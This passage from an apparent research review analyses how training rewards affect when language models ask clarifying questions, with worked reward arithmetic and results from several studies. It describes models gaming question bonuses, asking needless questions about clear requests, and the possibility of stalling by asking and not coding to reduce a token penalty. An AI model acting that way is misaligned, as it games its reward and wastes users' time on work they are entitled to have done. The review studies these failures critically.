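Stalling is harder to count. *Dialogue Telemetry* (2026) proposes a Stalling Index for systems that gather information through dialogue. The index rises when a system keeps asking about the same category, gets similar replies and learns little. An evasive person can cause that pattern as easily as a bad question can, and the index isn't designed to distinguish the two. It also doesn't measure whether the system had other work it could have started.

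*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes software that runs scientific agents and counts consecutive turns in which an agent makes no lasting change to the project's files or shared notes. An agent can't reset the count by writing more text. The software doesn't stop an agent for a high count, because an agent may reasonably spend many turns reading or waiting for a long job. To detect stalling, a researcher would have to combine this count with a list of the work the agent could still do.

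### When is a question worth its price?

Let *p* be the chance that the model succeeds if it acts now, and *q* its chance after the user's reply, averaged over the replies the user might give. The question price *c* is the amount subtracted from the reward for each question. If a right result earns +1 and a wrong one −1, the average rewards are

acting now: 2*p* − 1

asking first: 2*q* − 1 − *c*.

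Asking therefore pays when

2(*q* − *p*) > *c*.

The factor of 2 appears because replacing a wrong result with a right one raises the score from −1 to +1. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the condition becomes *q* − *p* > *c*. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) states it this way for a model rewarded for accuracy. When *c* is 0.1, a question has to raise the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points under the first scoring and more than 10 under the second. In the jacket example, *q* is 1, so the first condition gives the same break-even point as before, *p* = 0.95.

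The table applies the first condition to five questions. The last column adds a bonus of 0.15 for asking, whatever the result.

| Chance of success before and after the reply | Price 0 | Price 0.1 | Price 0.1, bonus 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 1.00 | ask | ask | ask |
| 0.90 → 0.96 | ask | ask | ask |
| 0.97 → 0.98 | ask | act | ask |
| 0.98 → 0.98 | no difference | act | ask |
| 0.90 → 0.85 (misleading reply) | act | act | act |

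Without a penalty for asking, the reward favors any question that helps, even one that raises the chance of success from 97% to 98%. When the reply makes no difference, the reward is the same whether or not the model asks, so training doesn't discourage such questions in a model that already asks them. This fits PPP's preliminary test, in which an agent trained without a bonus or penalties for questions asked many poor ones.

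### What a bonus does to the condition

If the model earns a bonus *b* for asking, asking increases its reward when 2(*q* − *p*) + *b* > *c*. Once *b* exceeds the penalty *c*, the model gains even by asking questions whose answers change nothing.

CollabLLM's interactivity score can work as such a bonus. In the coding task of Wu and colleagues, working code adds 1 to the reward and each token subtracts 0.0005. Asking then pays when

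(*q* − *p*) + Δ*J* > 0.0005*n*,

where Δ*J* is the change in the judge's interactivity score and *n* is the number of tokens that the question and reply add. For an exchange of 40 tokens, the right-hand side is 0.02. A useless question would pay if it raised the judge's score by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge's instructions call for relevant questions, but this helps only if the judge can tell which ones are relevant.

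The bonus for asking in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* depends on whether the query is ambiguous. Asking about a clear query carries a penalty of 0.3, so it raises the total reward only if the reply improves the answer's F1 by more than 0.3. However, the model has to decide without seeing the label. If it estimates that the query is ambiguous with probability *a* and that the reply will raise F1 by *g*, asking raises the expected reward when *g* + 0.9*a* > 0.3. If *g* is 0.1, this holds whenever *a* is above 0.22. A model that follows this rule will ask about many clear queries, because it asks even when a query is probably clear.

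### Questions on clear requests

The best evidence that this kind of training can increase over-asking comes from testing CollabLLM's coding version on Abg-CoQA, the set of reading questions. The last column below assumes that 12% of the test questions were ambiguous, a rough estimate from the published F1 scores.

| Model | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Share of its questions that concern ambiguous items |
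|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% | about 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the starting model | 16.3% | 9.6% | about 19% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% | about 21% |

Training roughly tripled how often the model asked for clarification, on both ambiguous and clear questions. The model became slightly more selective, but about four in five of its requests for clarification were still on questions that were already clear. Wu and colleagues describe its accuracy on clear questions as high, although the share it answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%.

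The extra questions could still be worthwhile overall. Suppose each ambiguous item has two equally likely meanings, the user's reply settles which one they meant, and the model otherwise answers correctly. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one scores −1, and each question subtracts *c*, then an extra question gains 1 − *c* on an ambiguous item and loses *c* on a clear one. At the rates in the table, the total gains exceed the total losses when *c* is below about 0.22. Users would still be better off with a model that asked only the useful questions.

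The coding data may explain the poor selectivity. The simulated user had a full goal that the model couldn't see, so the model probably had little practice with requests that were complete from the start. CIGAsk trained on clear queries and was penalized for asking about them, but it still asked about 26% of the clear queries on PACIFIC.

On unfamiliar questions, the model asked much less. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* tested CIGAsk on 500 questions from each of two general-knowledge sets, and CIGAsk asked for clarification on 5.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of the NQ Open questions. When it had to answer directly, it scored slightly higher than the original model on both sets, so learning to ask hadn't damaged its ordinary question answering.

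The paper takes the low rates as a sign that the model doesn't over-ask. That conclusion is less certain for NQ Open, the source of the Google questions in AmbigQA. Min and colleagues found that 47% of AmbigQA's training questions were ambiguous. If the sample from NQ Open was similar, CIGAsk asked about at most a fifth of the ambiguous questions, which looks more like under-asking. Without ambiguity labels for these two sets, the rates can't show whether the model asked at the right times.

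### Over-asking without this training

Models can ask too many questions even without training on a multi-turn-aware reward. In the same paper, when a prompt let Qwen2.5 7B choose at each step whether to ask or answer, the model asked questions on 41.0% of clear PACIFIC queries and 32.9% of ambiguous ones. When another prompt required a question every time, F1 was 0.177, compared with 0.312 when the model answered directly. Wu and colleagues also found that their prompted Llama often asked unnecessary questions.

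More capable models also differ in how often they ask too much. Pu and colleagues used a language model as a judge to find faults in the LHAW attempts that contained questions. The judge flagged over-asking in 38% of GPT-5.2's attempts, compared with 8% to 22% for the other four models. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked roughly 500 questions over 300 attempts, and its success rate rose by 32 points. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 31 points with about 240 questions. The judge also flagged under-asking in 21% to 31% of each model's attempts, so a model can ask about the wrong things and still miss what it needed to ask.

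*PersonaCUABench* (2026) finds a similar mixture in newer computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software on a user's behalf. On information tasks, where users most often left out a requirement, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked for clarification in more than 5% of runs. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

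Some of the questions about stated requirements may have been confirmations the user wanted. On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked questions in 78% of runs where the user had requested a review first, mostly to confirm, and in 16% of runs where the user had told them to go ahead. Questions were also less likely to help because 78% of the simulated user's answers added details that weren't in the task and 9% contradicted it. Across runs of the same task, asking went with better results for four models and worse results for five.

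These studies tested general-purpose models, so they can't show what multi-turn-aware rewards do. But because those models also ask unnecessary questions, the same behavior in a model trained with these rewards may have another cause. A fair comparison tests the same model before and after training, as the CollabLLM test did.

Reinforcement learning can also remove unnecessary questions. After supervised fine-tuning, CLARITI often asked for facts that the software issue already contained. Vijayvargiya and colleagues give the example of asking which exit code the build returned when the issue already reports exit code 1. Early in training, most of CLARITI's question sets failed the reward's redundancy check, but it later learned to pass.

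CLARITI sometimes asked no questions. It asked none about one issue with the plotting library Matplotlib, while GPT-5 Nano asked only for facts it already had and GPT-5 asked only for facts the user couldn't supply. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think CLARITI's silence is probably a by-product of the reward for good questions, since they didn't train the model specifically to stay silent.

### Training that leaves a model asking too little

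In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping game, one GRPO run stopped asking second questions. When ArCHer asked the wrong number of questions on the harder episodes, it usually asked too few. Without its bonus, CIGAsk also asked no questions about most ambiguous queries.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested when a model stops asking questions on a longer task. They removed between 1 and 15 details from each of a set of detailed photograph descriptions and trained Qwen3 8B to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The reward was the share of removed details that the model's final description included, with no penalty for asking questions. They trained one version with a patient user who answered every question and the other with an impatient user who could stop answering at any point.

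During training, the program had the model ask one question for each missing detail, unless the user stopped first. In some tests, the model could instead decide when to stop, with a limit of two questions per missing detail. Letting the model decide reduced the number of questions that patient simulated users answered, compared with the fixed number, by an average of 1.9 for the version trained with a patient user and 4.8 for the version trained with an impatient one. Across all settings, the share of details recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower when the models chose when to stop. When the reward included no penalty for asking, the models asked too few questions, because more would have increased the reward.

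Training hadn't made the model ask less, though. When users were impatient and the model was free to stop asking, the untrained model recovered about 13% of the missing details, no more than the 15% it recovered without asking anything. The trained versions recovered 62% and 58%. They had learned to ask useful questions, but they never had to decide during training when they had asked enough.

In long tasks, a model that asks the right number of questions can still ask them too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, supplied missing information to agents at chosen points in more than 6,000 runs. Agents did worse when they received it after the midpoint than when they never received it. In 300 other sessions, the agents chose when to ask, and none of the frontier models asked within the period that had worked best. They ranged from over-asking, in 52%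 of sessions, to never asking.

### Fewer questions, longer questions

Counting questions can understate the user's effort. When Pranav M R and colleagues had the trained and untrained models ask the same number of questions, training made each question 22 to 37 words longer and each simulated reply 7 to 10 words longer, adding about 190 to 370 words to a whole conversation. The model was supposed to ask about one detail at a time, but the longer questions may have covered several. If so, a fixed penalty per question would encourage the model to combine them.

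The researchers then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions to compare the untrained model with the version trained on patient users. Each participant looked at a picture, asked an assistant to recreate it, and answered up to 15 questions. With the trained model, the final images matched the originals better, participants answered fewer questions, and the interaction took less total time. This is good evidence that the training doesn't have to waste people's time, even though it made the questions longer in simulation.

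However, the study didn't test whether the model would stop asking at the right time, because the assistant asked another question every turn until the participant ended the conversation or reached the limit. Participants may have answered fewer questions because they were satisfied sooner, or because the questions were more tiring. The better images make the first explanation more likely.

Other human studies also give little sign that asking wastes time overall. CollabLLM's users finished sooner than users of the untrained model, and PPP's participants were mostly content with the number of questions. But neither study measured how many questions the model asked when a request was already clear.

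Pausing to ask for confirmation can even save time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 48 people supervised agents on multi-step tasks. Asking for confirmation during the task cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Earlier in the same research, people were dissatisfied with checking only at the end, presumably because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Stopping to confirm a step isn't stalling if later steps depend on it.

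### Has anyone shown stalling?

None of these studies measured whether models ask more often after training than before while they still have work they could do, so none of them can show that training causes stalling.

The closest case to stalling is the version of STaR-GATE that was trained only on questions and stopped answering. Because that model practiced only asking, its failure doesn't show that a reward for the final result leads to stalling. Deng and colleagues' clarifier also learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add, but a separate agent did the work.

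Long conversations can also come from repeated errors, so the number of turns alone doesn't prove that a model is stalling. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tracked how often a tool-using agent trained with GRPO used all 16 of its turns. The agent got stuck repeating failed tool calls because the conversation history didn't record that they had failed.

CollabLLM's reward gives a reason to worry about stalling. In the coding tests, the best-known trained version succeeded 13.0% of the time and wrote about 1,310 tokens per conversation. In the reward formula, success would add 0.13 on average and those tokens would subtract about 0.66. A model that asked five short questions, used 200 tokens including the replies, and never wrote any code would lose the 0.13 for success but reduce the token penalty by about 0.56. It would earn a higher reward unless the judge lowered its interactivity score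 by more than about 0.43.

That calculation uses the lengths of test conversations, and training conversations may have been shorter. CollabLLM also solved slightly more coding problems than the prompted Llama, so the tests didn't show it avoiding the work. One possible reason is that it first learned from GPT-4o's conversations, which presumably included code, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen stalling if the model already stalls sometimes.

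Most of these experiments also leave out the time users take to reply, which is one reason stalling is a problem in real use. Suppose an agent has 20 minutes of work that doesn't depend on the missing detail and 5 minutes that does, and the user takes 30 minutes to answer. The agent finishes in 35 minutes if it keeps working after it asks, but in 55 if it waits for the answer before doing anything else.

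*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which several agents share one busy person. In each period, an agent can search existing records for a missing detail, do work that doesn't depend on that detail, or submit a question. In this model, having more independent work can make it better to ask sooner, presumably because the agent can keep working while it waits for an answer.

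Because simulated users normally reply at once and the rewards count turns or tokens instead of minutes, an agent that stops working while it waits for an answer scores the same as one that continues with the rest of its task. This kind of training therefore gives agents no incentive to keep working while they wait.

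## How can the price of a question be set?

Whether a question counts as over-asking depends on the price set for asking it. Researchers usually just pick a price, and Khebour and Krishnaswamy, for example, chose 0.1.

### One request at three prices

Suppose a returning customer tells a shop's assistant to order "another of those jackets". Going by past orders, the assistant has an 80% chance of picking the right color and, independently, a 96% chance of picking the right size. The order scores +1 if both are right and −1 otherwise.

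| What the assistant does | Chance the order is right | Price 0.05 | Price 0.1 | Price 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders without asking | 0.768 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| Asks about the size | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Asks about the color | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Asks about the color, then the size | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Best choice | | ask both | ask about the color | order now |

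The size question stops being worth asking at a price of 0.08, and the color question at 0.384.

The assistant could also ask for the color and size in one message. If the program charges per message, this scores 0.95 at the lowest price and 0.90 at the middle one, better than anything in the table. Charging once is reasonable for two short details, but the same rule would also charge only once for a message containing ten questions.

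### What each restraint leaves unpunished

A fixed price is one of several ways to limit questions, and each has gaps.

| Restraint | Example | What it leaves unpunished |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price per question | The shopping game | Questions that are hard to answer, or several packed into one |
| Penalty per token | CollabLLM | Short questions that take the user a lot of work |
| Ties go to the direct answer | Double-turn preferences | Any question that helps, however slightly |
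| Cap on the number of questions | The shopping game, alongside its price | Useless questions below the cap |
| Penalty for asking about requests labeled clear | CIGAsk | Useless questions about ambiguous requests |
| Penalty scaled to the user's effort | PPP | Any number of easy questions |

Asking a user for the serial number on the back of a boiler might take 30 tokens, including the reply. At CollabLLM's rate for coding tasks, that would subtract 0.015 from the reward, even if the user had to go down to the basement to read the number. The tie rule sets a price barely above zero, so it favors asking a question that corrects the answer for one user in fifty, even though the other 49 gain nothing by answering. A price of 0.1 would rule that question out, because it adds only 0.04 to the average score.

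CIGAsk's penalty and bonus depend on whether the model asks for clarification at all during a conversation. A second question about an ambiguous query doesn't change them, so only the information-gain reward can discourage it.

A cap on the number of questions is easy to apply to a model that has already been trained. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested caps on eight models in customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users. Without a cap, the agents asked 2.84 questions per session. Caps of one to three questions preserved 86% to 94% of the task reward and reduced a measure called user-attention cost by 36% to 73%. The caps excluded exchanges that the task's rules require, such as identity checks. Otherwise, an agent could reach its cap before the user gives the confirmation it needs to change an order.

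The attention cost of one question is

1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10),

where *r* is a judge model's score for how easy the question is to read and *v* is its score for how useful the answer should be. A clear, necessary question costs 1, and an unreadable, avoidable one costs 3. For example, asking a customer to confirm their only order costs more than proposing a replacement that only the customer can approve, although each is one question.

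Under a cap, the agent still has to choose which questions to keep. When it also checked each proposed question against a record of what the user had already told it, demand on the user's attention fell by another 13%, while average task reward fell only from 44.7 to 43.9 out of 100.

*Ask When It Pays* uses a different kind of price to evaluate agents that search for a particular object. In *Ask When It Pays* (2026), a successful search scores

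exp(−Σ *wₜnₜ*),

where *nₜ* is the number of questions of type *t* and *wₜ* is the penalty for that type. Repeated questions are charged again. A failed search scores zero regardless, so questions asked along the way cost nothing. This makes asking cheap when success is unlikely. With a penalty of 0.1, a question that raises the chance of success from 10% to 12% is worth asking, while one that raises it from 90% to 96% isn't.

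Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) directly penalize repeated asking in AgentAsk, a small model that checks the messages AI agents pass to one another. AgentAsk gets +1 for a question that leaves nothing more to clarify, −1 for one that leaves another question needed, and 0 for staying silent. It also loses λ × max(*n* − 1, 0), where *n* is the number of recent questions, so the first question carries no penalty, the second a penalty of λ and the third 2λ. On a set of programming problems, removing this penalty made the system slower and lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 81.3%, a drop of about twice the reported standard deviation.

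As written, AgentAsk's reward also gives +1 for a question about a message that was already clear, because nothing is left to clarify afterwards. AgentAsk directs its questions to other agents, so the penalties represent delay and computation rather than demands on a person's patience.

### A price the model can read

Each of these restraints builds a single trade-off into the system. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, by Berant, Chen and colleagues at Google, instead puts the price of a question in the model's prompt. It trains a single policy to ask freely when that price is low and less often when it is high.

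The policy can answer one meaning of a query, answer several meanings at once, or ask a question. If a user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has, it could give the men's total, give the totals for both the men's and women's teams, or ask which team the user means. The reward is

*R* = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer).

Accuracy is measured as F1 out of 100, so an α of 20 corresponds to a price of 0.2 when a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. A question that raises expected accuracy by 10 points is worth asking when α is 2 but not when it is 20. If answering both meanings also adds 10 points but takes 12 more words, it is worth doing when β is 0.7 but not when it is 5.

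Training repeats the following steps three times:

1. The program gives a simulated user a query and its intended meaning. The assistant sees the query and two randomly chosen prices, with α set to 0, 2 or 20 and β to 0.1, 0.7 or 5.
2. The two hold 192 conversations, each with at most one clarifying question.
3. The program discards conversations with very inaccurate answers or in which the user ignored what the assistant said.
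4. For each query and pair of prices, it groups the conversations by the assistant's actions, such as asking and then answering. It finds the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all the query's meanings.
5. For each meaning, it keeps the highest-scoring conversation that followed that sequence. It then fine-tunes the assistant on its own turns in those conversations.

The fourth step guards against lucky guesses. In the highest-scoring conversation about Louisville, the assistant might have assumed the user meant the men's team and happened to be right. After one round of training without grouping, the average reward on ambiguous AmbigQA questions was −11.5, compared with 2.0 with grouping. On ambiguous PACIFIC questions, the difference was only about one point.

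Berant and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B as both the assistant and the user. The table gives average rewards over all nine pairs of prices.

| Policy | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, clear | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1.3 | 26.7 | 42.4 | 56.9 |
| Always asks, then answers | −9.6 | 8.9 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| Prompted to reason about the prices | −20.1 | −5.0 | 33.0 | 52.1 |
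| Fine-tuned on direct answers | 3.6 | 31.0 | 13.6 | 41.8 |
| Trained with the prices | 6.6 | 31.4 | 54.3 | 65.7 |
| Best actions chosen in hindsight | 15.8 | 42.1 | 65.2 | 71.0 |

On clear AmbigQA questions, training with the prices did barely better than fine-tuning on direct answers, so most of the gain probably came from better answers. The results on PACIFIC are more convincing. Always asking raised F1 on its ambiguous questions by about 10 points, which is worth a price of 0 or 2 but not 20. A policy that is given the price can therefore ask more often when the price is low.

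The next table shows how often models asked a question at each price.

| Model | Test | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | AmbigQA | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | AmbigQA | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | AmbigQA | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained | PACIFIC | 35.4% | 29.4% | 12.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, prompted | PACIFIC | 19.8% | 17.9% | 17.4% |

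Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for asking rose. Gemini 3 Flash asked fewer, even without this training, so newer models may need less of it. However, it still earned a low reward because it too often answered several possible meanings of a request at once.

The trained model was better at adjusting its overall rate of asking than at choosing which questions to drop. The researchers worked out which AmbigQA questions should change from asking to not asking, or the reverse, when α rose from 0 to 20. The model made the right change in 45% of those cases, and 49% of the changes it made were right. On PACIFIC, the figures were 62% and 58%.

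At prices between those used in training, the policy also asked questions at rates between those for the neighboring trained prices, on both datasets. This is good evidence that the model treats the price as a quantity and hasn't just memorized three settings. But the test didn't measure whether the model chose the right questions, and results for prices between 0 and 20 don't show what it would do at 50.

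### Different users and different mistakes

Someone still has to supply the number. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring it from users' preferences or feedback, but leave that to future work.

In the jacket example, no single price suits both a patient customer, whose own price is 0.05, and a hurried one, whose price is 0.5. An assistant trained at a price of 0.1 asks everyone only about the color. The patient customer then gets a score of 0.87, but would get 0.90 if the assistant asked both questions. The hurried customer gets 0.42, but would get 0.536 if the assistant ordered immediately.

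Zhang and colleagues therefore propose reporting the price at which two policies are equally good. Suppose a cap lowers task reward by 5 points and saves 2 units of attention cost. Users who would give up more than 2.5 points to avoid one unit should prefer the cap, and users who would give up less should prefer the agent without it. A developer can then compare policies without knowing each user's price, but still has to estimate that price to choose a policy for a particular user.

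The seriousness of a mistake also matters. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a right answer was worth 1 when agents guessed an animal and 10 when they diagnosed a disease. The paper's method asks the best available question if the expected gain in score exceeds its price.

A question that raises the chance of a right answer by 5 percentage points is worth 0.05 in the animal game and 0.5 in the diagnosis. At a price of 0.1, the agent should ask it only in the diagnosis. A rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" can't make this distinction.

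Dong and colleagues' method needs no training, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 settings. Zhang and colleagues adapted it for customer service and found no such benefit. Their version had an attention cost of 30.7 out of 100, slightly above the 29.5 for agents with no restraint. But it scored questions by information gain instead of the expected improvement in the result, so it didn't test the original method directly.

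Training rewards can reflect the stakes by changing the score for a mistake while keeping the price of a question fixed. If the jacket were nonrefundable and a wrong order scored −10, ordering without asking would average −1.55. Asking about the color would average 0.06 even at a price of 0.5, so the assistant should now ask, although it was right not to under the earlier scoring.

### Measuring the burden on people

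A simulated user acts annoyed only if the researcher programs it to. A penalty that rises with each question, like AgentAsk's, could stand in for a real user's fading patience, but the researcher has to decide how fast it rises. If the simulated user can quit, the researcher also has to decide when it does.

People's judgments can test a proposed price. Zhang and colleagues showed annotators pairs of conversations with the same number of questions and asked which took more effort. Excluding ties, the annotators agreed with the attention cost 75% of the time, so readability and usefulness capture some effort that counting questions misses. The researchers fixed the formula's weights beforehand rather than fitting them to the annotators' answers. The comparison also doesn't show how much task success a user would give up to avoid a question.

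The time a user spends answering a question may overstate its burden, because the question can save time later. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who answered clarifying questions spent 55 seconds on average reviewing each response, about 23% less than participants who weren't asked any. They also completed their evaluation of each response in about 27% less time.

However, they spent less time on wrong responses as well as right ones. If answering questions made people trust the response more than they should, they saved some of the time by checking less carefully, and a price based on total time would count that as a benefit.
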